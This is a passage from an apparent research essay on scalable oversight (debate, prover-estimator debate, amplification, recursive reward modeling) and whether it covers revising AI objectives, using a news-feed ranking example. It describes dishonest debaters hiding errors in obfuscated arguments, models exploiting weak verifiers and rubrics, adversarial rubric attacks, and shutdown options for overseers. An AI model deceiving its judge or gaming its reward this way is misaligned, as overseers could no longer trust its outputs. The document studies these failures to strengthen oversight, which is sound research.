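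Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is an example. Black can force a win if Black has a first move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a second move, and so on until the game ends. Nobody could examine all the possible games, but a beginner can find out whether Black can force a win by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. But a human judge who already believes a false statement may reject every rebuttal, and one who has to weigh many pieces of evidence may not reach the right conclusion by examining just one. Irving and colleagues suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above this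 threshold, and propose using several judges or selecting better ones if human judges fall below it.

### Arguments with errors that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power has turned out to matter a lot. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions. They found the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the error.

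Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding any. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: that there are no factors below some number X, and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but reliably picking the false one in every round would amount to factoring the number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time.

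The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater defends a long chain of steps and the other insists that there is an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one. In the feed task, suppose the claimant has miscounted exactly one post, and the challenger knows that the total is wrong but not where. If the challenger picks a half at random each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the miscounted post.

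One response is to require the debaters to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols of this kind in which the system arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing power is limited. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the complete argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

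### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the short path through a large argument but changes the challenger's job. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The claimant becomes a prover, which looks for mistakes in these probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
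2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains if it named the direction of the error correctly and loses if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
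6. At the last level, human judgment replaces the estimator's next set of probabilities and settles the score.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, with a 20 percent chance for each, which is consistent with rejecting the original claim. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the error the same way again, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, even though the estimator never finds the error.

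An honest prover has to be able to earn more than this, which requires that it can answer all of its own subclaims and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

A small ρ means that small errors in the parts do little damage to the whole. The exact number of false posts in the feed is unstable because one misjudged post changes it, but the claim that most posts are accurate can be much more stable. If 683 of the 1,024 posts are accurate, 171 of those would have to be inaccurate to overturn the majority, so ρ is 683/171, or about 4. If only 513 are accurate, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 513. A mathematical proof that needs every step is just as fragile.

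Under these conditions, an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum expected reward. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers earn. A prover trained to the resulting equilibrium answers almost all questions correctly. The prover loses if a true claim has no stable argument, so the protocol gives up some usefulness to remain safe.

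The July 2026 version redefines stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected theorem holds only on average over many questions, so it allows occasional wrong answers. Another limitation is that the winning estimator may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both limitations for the same class of arguments. In their protocol, the challenger calculates how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger draws a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion. Suppose a prover argues that most of the 1,024 posts are accurate because 683 of them are. If most are not accurate, at least 171 of the 683 must be inaccurate, so a random draw has about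 a one in four chance of finding one. The challenger doesn't need to know which posts are inaccurate. Honesty is each system's best strategy on every question, whatever its opponent does.

Arguments with more levels are harder to check. An argument would have three levels if judging each post meant weighing many sources, and judging each source meant weighing many documents. If ρ were 4 at each level, a debate would catch a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each level had 1,024 parts, checking everything would take over a billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of questions put to human judgment must grow at least in proportion to ρ raised to the number of levels, for any protocol that can only ask for judgments and can't inspect how people make them.

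### Counting the judge's work

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) the judge must inspect, across the question and the debate, to decide correctly.

The judge needs to read only a few bits because of a technique called cross-examination. The claimant writes out every step of a computation, and the challenger points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads which step this is, then checks only that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit. A computation with about a million steps requires 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and 3 check it.

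Their main theorem is that the number of bits needs to grow only logarithmically with the question's length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the judge use a hint of polynomial length that depends only on how long the question is. They also show that no debate can do substantially better when the answer depends on every bit of the question.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. Li and colleagues' count is higher because their challenger may have to search for that step. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort, since checking one logical step is much easier than deciding whether a post is misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when debaters have limited computing power or when a debate requires asking people about their values.

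### Amplification

Amplification involves no contest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have a person answer hard questions with help from several copies of an AI system, while the system learns to give the team's answers by itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) condenses the idea to repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. In Christiano and colleagues' version, four processes run at the same time:

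1. A person takes a question, asks copies of the system a series of subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers record each of the person's decisions.
2. Developers train a second model to imitate these decisions, because human time is scarce.
3. This second model takes the person's place and, together with copies of the system, answers many more questions.
4. The system learns to produce the team's answers directly, without splitting the questions. Researchers call this distillation.

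At first, the system's answers are random, so the person has no useful help and can judge only whether a single post contains a false claim. The system learns to do the same. The person can then count the false posts in a pair by asking the system about each one and adding the replies, and the system learns to answer for pairs directly. After ten doublings, it can answer for all 1,024 posts. Throughout the process, the person only has to check single posts and add two numbers at a time.

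The argument for amplification is that the system always has something better to imitate. This requires that a person coordinating several copies of the system can outperform a single copy, so hard questions must split into easier ones whose answers help answer the hard ones. Even a small, inefficient improvement would be enough, such as ten copies together doing 10 percent better than one.

Christiano and colleagues also describe how a team might compare two designs for a public transit system. The person could ask about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and the copies could split these further, into construction costs or the needs of particular groups of riders. Combining the replies takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. The hope is that the system learns these judgments from how the person combines the replies, without anyone writing them down as an objective.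 The first tests used five algorithmic puzzles and a program in the person's place, so they can't show whether people can split questions like this.

Small errors may also add up. Christiano and colleagues found that the team answered harder questions slightly less accurately than the system answered the easier ones they depended on, because several replies had to be right at once. If the system judged each post correctly 99 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 1,024 right only about once in 30,000 attempts. A rough count could still be useful with a few errors, but an argument that needs every part to be correct would fail. Barnes and Christiano similarly expect obfuscated arguments to limit amplification, because the person may combine replies that contain an error nobody can find.

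### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling is the closest of the three to RLHF, because the person rates finished outcomes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, extend ordinary reward modeling to outcomes that the user can't evaluate alone:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help.
2. A₁ helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, for example by summarizing it or checking facts.
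3. The user's feedback, given with this help, trains the reward model for A₂.
4. A₂ then helps the user evaluate A₃, and in general agent k−1 helps to evaluate agent k.

To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for instance, the user could rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel.

Leike and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that AI systems can learn users' intentions accurately enough, which they find plausible because most people can learn what others want, and machine learning can pick up vague concepts from enough examples. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The widespread belief that P and NP are different supports this, since NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Leike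 and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail when the answer is very short, such as a yes or no, but expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

The number of false posts is a short answer of this kind, because checking "96" alone takes as much work as counting the posts. The user should therefore ask A₂ for a report that lists each false post with a source that contradicts it. The user can first train A₁ to check whether a source contradicts a post, which is easy to judge one post at a time. A₁ then marks the doubtful entries in A₂'s reports, and the user consults these marks when rating the reports.

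A₁ checks only the posts on the list, so A₂ could earn high ratings by listing a few obvious cases and leaving out everything difficult. Leike and colleagues warn that the user must divide an evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters, since the new agent may optimize any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the same danger for incomplete proxies. One proposed remedy is to have one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for what is missing.

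Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. They argue that if errors stay bounded and reward modeling works at each step, one could show by induction that the whole sequence of agents is aligned. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next.

In "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", Leike et al. explicitly set aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. They aim to align one agent with one user, and they expect the method to work for any preferences if there is enough feedback. In the feed task, the method would take one person's idea of a false claim as given.

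### What the methods ask of the person

| Method | What the person judges | Help from AI systems | What must be true of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which of two systems won, often by settling one small point | Each system looks for errors in the other's case | They settle small points correctly, even when the answer contradicts their beliefs |
| Amplification | Which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies | Copies of the system answer the subquestions | They can split questions and combine replies well enough for the team to beat a single copy |
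| Recursive reward modeling | How good a finished outcome is | Previously trained agents check parts of the outcome | With help, they can recognize a good outcome, and their evaluation covers everything that matters |

The methods also differ in who has to find the important subquestion. In ordinary amplification the person has to find it, whereas in debate an opponent has a reason to do so. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a vacation. If a judge can compare any two destinations, a debate needs only two statements, because an opponent can refute a poor suggestion by naming a better one. Amplification would need about ten levels of comparisons to choose among a thousand destinations. Training the questioner to expose inconsistencies would remove this difference and make amplification more like debate.

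Even if everything else works, a judge who makes the same mistake every time will pass it on to the system being trained. For example, a judge who always mistakes satire for false claims would side with the debater that counts satirical posts as false, teach an amplified system to count them as false, and, in recursive reward modeling, give higher ratings to reports that list them.

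## Four ways the two problems could be related

Suppose a team finds that its judge labels satire as false claims. The team can overturn those verdicts one at a time, which is output judgment, or rewrite the judge's definition of a false claim, which is objective revision. Whether the revision also counts as scalable oversight depends on how one defines the field and on what an AI assistant contributes.

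### What the definitions include

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early definition of scalable oversight. It assumes a designer who knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but doesn't have the resources to do so often. In the paper's example, the real objective of an office-cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting safe behavior out of a small number of thorough evaluations.

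This definition allows one kind of revision, which is changing the proxy. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, a thorough inspection shows that visible dirt has become a bad proxy, and Amodei and colleagues include learning when such proxies are valid in the problem. They also count rules supplied by users as a possible form of oversight. But the thorough inspection remains the standard. They treat a designer's having the wrong standard as a separate problem, in which they include side effects and reward hacking.

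*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, so a better reward function could count. However, the aim is for a system to apply its abilities to goals "that we choose", so choosing the goals falls outside the definition. The definition also leaves out revisions that have nothing to do with superior skill, since an incomplete proxy can do harm even when the system knows no more than the person.

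In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris asks for techniques that let people assess whether an action an AI has taken or proposed is good, even if the AI is very knowledgeable. A rubric is plausibly a proposed action if an AI drafts it, but not if an engineer writes it. Revision also differs from the main use Shlegeris has in mind, which involves a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand but only by spending a prohibitive amount of time. A company that changes its rubric once a month can spend weeks of staff time on the change. Its difficulty is more likely to be what Shlegeris calls latency, when a good judgment arrives too late to be useful.

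*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for debate and related methods. The goal is feedback on a single input and output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for the output and could reflect on it without limit. Like revision, these methods are meant to deal with flawed specifications, but they do so by improving feedback on individual outputs. The paper mentions in passing that people may find it hard to verify that a set of written principles is correct, and presents debate as a way to help with such difficulties. A proposed set of principles can therefore be an output under the paper's definition. Deciding what the principles should achieve is a separate question, because the paper assumes that designers already have a policy in mind and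 that the technical job is to align the system to it.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines scalable oversight most broadly, as an effort to keep AI systems aligned with human intent even when they surpass human expertise. Almost any useful revision of a powerful system's objective would qualify. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes, in a list of arguments it calls dubious, the complaint that the term is overly broad because it can mean little more than getting superhuman AI systems to do what people want. Under such a broad definition, assisted revision is trivially a special case of scalable oversight, but that is no reason to expect a theorem about debate to apply to it.

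### Revision as a special case of oversight

With a narrower definition, the claim that assisted revision is a special case needs an argument:

1. When an AI assistant proposes a revision, the proposal is an output of an AI system.
2. To judge the proposal, a person has to predict what optimizing the new objective will do, which is hard to do unaided.
3. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided.
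4. Judging the proposal is therefore an instance of scalable oversight.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples supports this. An AI system writes a contract several thousand pages long, a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person judges whether those lines defeat the contract's purpose. A contract is like an objective because its value lies in what others do under it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the same parallel, since contract designers and AI designers both must translate their goals into something they can implement. If the contract counts as an output, it would be odd to exclude a ranking rubric just for being a set of rules.

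However, the argument covers only revisions that an AI system proposes. In He and Dragan's study, the experts wrote the new weights themselves. Apart from the driving, the only AI output they saw was a test case, and judging whether it was a good one did not require a debate. A defender of the special-case view could correctly reply that the hard question is the same whoever wrote the weights, and that an AI critic could help answer it. But the critic would then be helping people check their own work, and the definitions concern supervising an AI system's work.

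A more serious difficulty is that the effects of a revision depend on optimization that has not happened yet. Shah and colleagues' standard is that the person should understand everything that led the AI to its output. Suppose an assistant proposes rewarding posts that cite a source, for honest and sensible reasons. A person who understood all of those reasons might still approve a rubric that fails because a ranking system later trained on it learns that posts with irrelevant links score just as well. The assistant concealed nothing, since it had not foreseen this failure. Shah and colleagues would class harm that an AI system causes unknowingly as a mistake rather than as misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of scope. A team can therefore oversee the proposal perfectly and still adopt a bad revision, which it will discover only by looking at what the new system does.

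### Output judgments as small revisions

Conversely, scalable oversight may be a special case of revising objectives. In RLHF, judgments of outputs help form the objective, and developers can collect more judgments after seeing how a system trained on that objective behaves. Each new judgment then changes the objective slightly, so the judgments that scalable oversight tries to improve would themselves be small revisions.

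Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a formal basis for this view. They treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behavior of the system. A person is more likely to choose an option if the behavior it stands for has a high reward:

P(choice | reward function r) ∝ exp(β × r(behavior that the choice stands for))

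As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliably the person chooses well. A person making a comparison chooses between two outputs, while a designer writing a reward chooses among all the rewards they could have written, each of which stands for the behavior it would produce. The system can use the same rule to update its belief about the true reward after either kind of choice. Researchers still use this framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, and other kinds of feedback.

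A common formula does not make the two kinds of choice equally informative. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the recommender's four attributes, and someone who makes no mistakes compares two feeds:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Feed B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the person picks feed A, the weight on revenue must be at least as large as the weight on diversity. We learn nothing from the choice about engagement quality or well-being, because they are the same in both feeds. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with two paths around a rug that both end at the goal. A robot can learn from comparing them that it should avoid the rug, but not that reaching the goal is good.

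Collecting more varied comparisons would help, and a neural network that works from raw text could learn to penalize something nobody had named, provided it differs between outputs and affects people's choices. But this isn't reliable, because raters who look at one feed for a minute may never see what a year of such feeds does to a community, in which case their choices won't reflect it. An engineer who writes "community well-being" into the objective doesn't depend on raters noticing the effect, but still has to find a way to measure well-being.

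The reverse view also leaves out judgments that aren't used to train a model, such as a moderator's decision to remove a post. Even in RLHF, the first batch of comparisons creates an objective rather than revising one. Some judgments of outputs therefore contribute to revisions, but that doesn't make scalable oversight a branch of objective revision.

### Oversight as a part of revision

Oversight could also be one part of revision. It would supply the information about the world that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes is available. Debate and amplification are meant to answer some of the questions a team faces before it chooses the next proxy, such as how many of a month's posts contained false claims.

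This view gives each problem a clear role and explains why efficient oversight matters to revision, even though revisions are rare. One revision may rest on thousands of judgments about outputs, so the team needs the high throughput that Shlegeris describes. It also needs those judgments before the revision interval ends, since even an accurate report can arrive too late to be useful.

But a good view of the state may not come from judging outputs. The Bluesky experiment detected the effects of engagement ranking by comparing whole feeds, and judging each post separately could not have revealed them. Community well-being is even harder to measure, since it also depends on events unrelated to the feed. Measuring it is primarily a problem for social science, not AI supervision. An AI system could run the analysis and write a report, which would then be an output that needs oversight, but that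 oversight would only check one possible way of measuring the state.

Debate and amplification also need someone to ask the question. If a team asks whether diversity has fallen, two systems can debate that question well without mentioning well-being. Scalable oversight can therefore provide only part of the information a reviser needs. Some revisions don't require it at all, as when an engineer watches a simulated car crash and changes a weight in the objective.

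### Overlap, and two methods in between

The remaining possibility is that the two problems overlap without either containing the other, so each can occur alone and both can occur together. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a clear case of oversight without revision. It places a control layer around a pretrained agent whose policy never changes. When the agent asks for help and the person chooses to oversee, the person can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down. An engineer who changes a ranking weight after reading user complaints revises an objective without supervising any AI system's work. A team that approves a rubric line drafted by an AI assistant is both revising an objective and supervising an AI system's work.

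Imitative generalization, an idea that Shah and colleagues credit to Christiano and Barnes, lies near the boundary. It has people judge a general explanation of some data instead of a separate answer to each question. Suppose users have labeled some posts from an election week as ones they regret reading, and a company wants to predict regret in quieter months:

1. A search procedure looks for a written explanation, z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the existing labels.
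2. People use the best explanation to label new posts.
3. A model learns to imitate those labels, so that it can handle many more posts.

The search maximizes a score with two parts:

score of z = log(how plausible people find z) + the sum over labeled posts of log P(label | post, z)

The explanations "users regret posts that name a candidate" and "users regret posts that insult someone" might fit the election-week labels equally well. If people find the explanation about insults 100 times as plausible, it scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6, and is selected. The two explanations would make very different predictions for a month without an election. A realistic explanation might be too long for anyone to assess alone, and people could then use debate or amplification to examine it.

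Imitative generalization is close to assisted revision, because people get help judging a general statement that will govern many later outputs. Shah and colleagues, however, group it with approaches that sidestep improving human oversight. It also has an advantage that revision often lacks, since the explanation has to predict existing labels and can be rejected if it predicts them poorly. A rubric for what the feed should promote has no such labels unless someone has already decided what the feed is for. Imitative generalization is also far from a working method. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that Christiano described the idea at a very high level and left much of the detail to work out.

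The other case in between is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot. Both share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The robot has to infer it from what the person does, so it has a reason to ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach. The person's best move may be a demonstration that would look inefficient if the robot weren't watching.

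*AI Alignment* lists CIRL as one of five main branches of scalable oversight, alongside debate, amplification, recursive reward modeling and extensions of RLHF. Under CIRL it includes inverse reward design and He and Dragan's assistant, which it describes as a tool to help people write more robust specifications. So at least one prominent survey already treats assisted revision of a reward as part of scalable oversight. According to the survey, though, CIRL works by removing the system's incentive to game oversight, not by strengthening the oversight. Amodei and colleagues discuss CIRL under side effects, which they class as a problem of having the wrong objective.

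The methods the survey groups together share an aim more than a method. No judge in CIRL decides between arguments, and nobody divides a hard evaluation into easier ones. Strictly speaking, the robot's objective doesn't change either. It always pursues the person's reward, and only its belief about that reward changes, though the new belief can alter its behavior as much as a new objective would. But Leike and colleagues point out that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. If the prior gives zero probability to every reward that includes well-being, no later evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' rule, and someone has to revise the prior by hand.

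Finding that the two problems overlap could still be uninformative, since most neighboring fields share a few methods and cases. The finding is useful here only if it identifies which acts belong to one problem and which belong to both.

### Five hard examples

| Act | Does a person judge an AI output? | Does the objective change? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an answer | Yes | Only if the verdict trains a reward model |
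| Approving a rubric line that an AI drafted | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting a metric | Only if an AI proposed it | Yes |
| Switching the system off | Usually, though the output may be a whole course of action | No, but the system stops pursuing it |
| Adding a concern nobody had named | Only if an AI suggested it | Yes |

Approving an answer is ordinary oversight, and it fits the reverse view only when the approval is later used for training. Approving a rubric line is the best example for the special-case view, but a person can judge the line in two ways. They can ask whether it describes a good post, which takes a minute, or what a system will do once rewarded for satisfying it, which may take an experiment. Treating the line as one more output makes it easy to answer only the first question.

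Designers can be right that a metric is flawed and still be wrong to delete it, because whether deletion helps depends on what remains in the proxy. Suppose the recommender's designers correctly judge that their measure of engagement quality is flawed, and remove it from a proxy that also contains revenue. Revenue would then rise to 10 and the other three attributes would fall to zero, for a final utility of 10, compared with about 14 if the metric had stayed.

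In both problems, a person can switch the system off. This is one of the person's three options at each revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and one of the overseer's options in Overman and Bayati's. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a comparison in which the person prefers the system halting now to whatever it was about to do. The comparison shows only which of the two courses of action the person prefers overall. If someone stops the feed at 7, 7, 1 and 1, the system can infer that continuing would have been worse, but not whether the person was worried about diversity, well-being or both, so it has little guidance for the next objective.

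Adding a concern nobody had named is the hardest example for every view except overlap. An assistant might notice that heavy users of the feed sleep less and suggest adding sleep to the objective. People could then use debate to check whether the pattern is real and whether the feed causes it, which would be scalable oversight. They would still have to decide whether the feed's designers should care about sleep, and how much. And if the proxy already holds as many attributes as it can, the team must remove one to add sleep, and the system will then start trading away the removed attribute.

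## Whether the theory of assisted judgment covers objectives

The theorems on debate cover questions with correct answers that a judge can confirm one small piece at a time. Whether a news feed makes people sleep less is a factual question, so two AI systems can debate it in roughly the setting the theorems cover. Whether the feed's objective is acceptable is a different kind of question, and objectives do not appear in any of the theorems. The following argument for extending the theorems to objectives builds on existing theory, but it is new and not a published result.

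### Acceptability as a claim to debate

Suppose a team wants to know whether it can adopt an objective, w. One way to state the claim is:

w is acceptable if, for every situation s in a given class, the behavior that optimizes w in s is acceptable to the person

A team with several candidates would ask whether any of them is acceptable, which puts "there exists" in front:

there exists an available objective w such that, for every situation s in the class, the behavior that optimizes w in s is acceptable to the person

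A debate with two statements can settle claims of this form. One AI system proposes a ranking rubric for the feed. The other, the critic, names a situation, such as election night, and predicts what a system trained on the rubric would put at the top. The judge inspects that one feed and decides whether it is acceptable. A good enough critic can find a situation that produces an unacceptable feed, unless the rubric is acceptable in every situation. Longer debates, in which the systems also argue about the critic's prediction, could settle more complicated claims, up to the PSPACE limit that Irving and colleagues proved.

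He and Dragan's assistant makes one move in this game, since it names a driving environment and the designer watches what the car does there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, have AI models play the game repeatedly to improve a rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect.
2. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
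3. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new rubric catches the defect and keeps the valid criteria. The next attack then begins.

In one of their examples, a rubric's only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Across nine test sets, their rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Most of the gain disappeared if the attacker did not have to write out an answer, or if its answers did not aim to defeat the rubric. Concrete counterexamples therefore seem to account for much of the gain, as we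 would expect from the debate argument. But AI models fill every role, including the quality judge, so the results don't show whether a person could do the judging.

### Predicting a stronger system

In the debate theorems, the judge can carry out the last check alone. For an objective, the last check includes a prediction, because "the behavior that optimizes w" is whatever a future system will do. He and Dragan's assistant could calculate this behavior because it had the rules governing the simulated cars and road. Nobody can calculate what a feed will look like after a year of training on a new rubric, especially if the trained system will be more capable than the systems in the debate. If the critic predicts that the feed will fill up with irrelevant citations and the claimant denies it, the judge has no real feed to inspect.

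The team could avoid the prediction by debating the stricter claim that, in every situation, every output that scores highly under w is acceptable. The critic then has to produce a bad output with a high score, as Yang and colleagues' attacker does, and the judge checks only its score and its quality. But this claim rules out many objectives that would work in practice, since a bad output counts against a rubric even if no system would ever produce it. The judge must also be able to recognize a bad output, which is easy when an answer places Paris in Asia but much harder when a feed's effects take a year to appear.

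The stricter claim also requires a critic that is as good at searching as the system that will later optimize the objective. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a model's exploitation of its verifier grows during training. Each time the verifier credited the model with meeting a new criterion, they checked whether three stronger models agreed. With a weak verifier, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions, so testing the model early in training would have understated the problem. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward.

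However, the kinds of error hardly changed during training. The verifiers gave credit for criteria that were only partly met, claims that an answer implied but didn't state, and answers on roughly the right topic. An early critic could therefore have found examples of each kind, even if it could not have predicted how common they would become.

### Situations that nobody listed

A claim about "every situation" depends on which situations it covers. If the team lists 1,000 situations, a debate can show at most that the rubric is acceptable in those 1,000. He and Dragan's pool of test environments limits their method in the same way. The team could instead let the critic name any situation. A critic with unlimited computing power would find a situation where the rubric is unacceptable if one existed, but a real critic might miss it.

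Random checks don't depend on the critic's skill, and recent proofs show that they can expose false answers under some conditions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give protocols in which an AI system justifies its answer without an opponent. Most of them require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share, ε, of the human judgments it relies on are wrong. If the system's answer is false, more than that share of the judgments it reports must then be false, so about 1/ε random checks will probably find one. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such checking more efficient by restoring the AI system to an earlier state between questions, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a test with a classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier consulted the classifier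 about 76 times, although the largest computation called it 67 million times.

A claim that a rubric is acceptable in every situation is not robust, because one wrong answer can change the verdict. Suppose the rubric is acceptable in 999 of 1,000 situations. An AI system could make it pass by misreporting the remaining one, and a random checker would have to look at nearly all the situations to be confident of catching the error. The team could settle for the claim that the rubric is acceptable in at least 99 percent of situations. If that claim were false, 300 random checks would find at least one bad situation more than 95 percent of the time. But the rare failures it allows might still do most of the damage, for example if a feed works well on 99 percent of days but fails on election night.

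### Concerns that the objective cannot express

In this kind of debate, a critic can raise objections based on things the objective leaves out. The judge decides whether the behavior is acceptable rather than whether it scores well, so the critic can point to falling well-being even if the rubric doesn't include it. The assistant described by He and Dragan cannot do this because it has access only to the features already in the reward.

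Even after a successful objection, the team doesn't know what to adopt instead. Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every available objective eventually does unlimited harm if nobody changes it, so none is acceptable if the class of situations includes unlimited optimization. A perfect debate would correctly reject every one, and the team would learn nothing about which to choose.

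A more useful claim is that w is acceptable until the next revision. In the same model, this can be true if the system wastes nothing and can't move far between revisions. This claim is also easier to judge, because the critic has to predict weeks of behavior instead of years. The team then has to hold a new debate at every revision.

### Whether evaluating an objective is easier than writing one

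Recursive reward modeling relies on evaluation being easier than producing the right behavior. This is often true when the evaluator is looking for a fault in an objective, since one bad case is enough to reject it. It is much less plausible when the evaluator has to approve the objective, because finding a good case doesn't show that the remaining cases are good.

Writing an objective such as a rubric, by contrast, can take a language model only seconds. But Mahmoud and colleagues had to train a model on their rubrics and compare its answers with the original model's to discover that the rubrics favored worse medical answers. Reading the rubrics would probably not have been enough. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one of the study's criteria, which rewards an answer for advising the user to see a healthcare provider before acting. Most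 reviewers would approve this criterion, but a model can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

Debate is therefore better suited to rejecting bad objectives than to certifying good ones. Rejection is still valuable because developers can usually fix a particular failure once they know about it, as Marklund and colleagues observe.

### Mistakes about the world and mistakes about values

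A judge might approve a bad objective because they misunderstand how the world works or because they misjudge what they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, offer definitions that help to separate these mistakes. In their framework, a person has expectations about which states a system should reach or avoid, and beliefs about how the system and its surroundings work. Two definitions follow:

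- A reward is sufficient in the person's eyes if every behavior they predict from it would meet all their expectations, assuming that their beliefs are true.
- Such a reward is misspecified if at least one behavior that is optimal for it in the real world breaks an expectation.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no reward that the supervisor endorses and that also works. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that the supervisor considers sufficient will therefore make the robot press the wrong switch.

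In a debate, an honest system that proposed the working reward would lose if the judge relied on their own beliefs. But which switch leads where is a factual question, so the systems could settle it first. Correcting the judge's belief makes the working reward acceptable to them without changing their values. Debate theory can help with this part of revising an objective.

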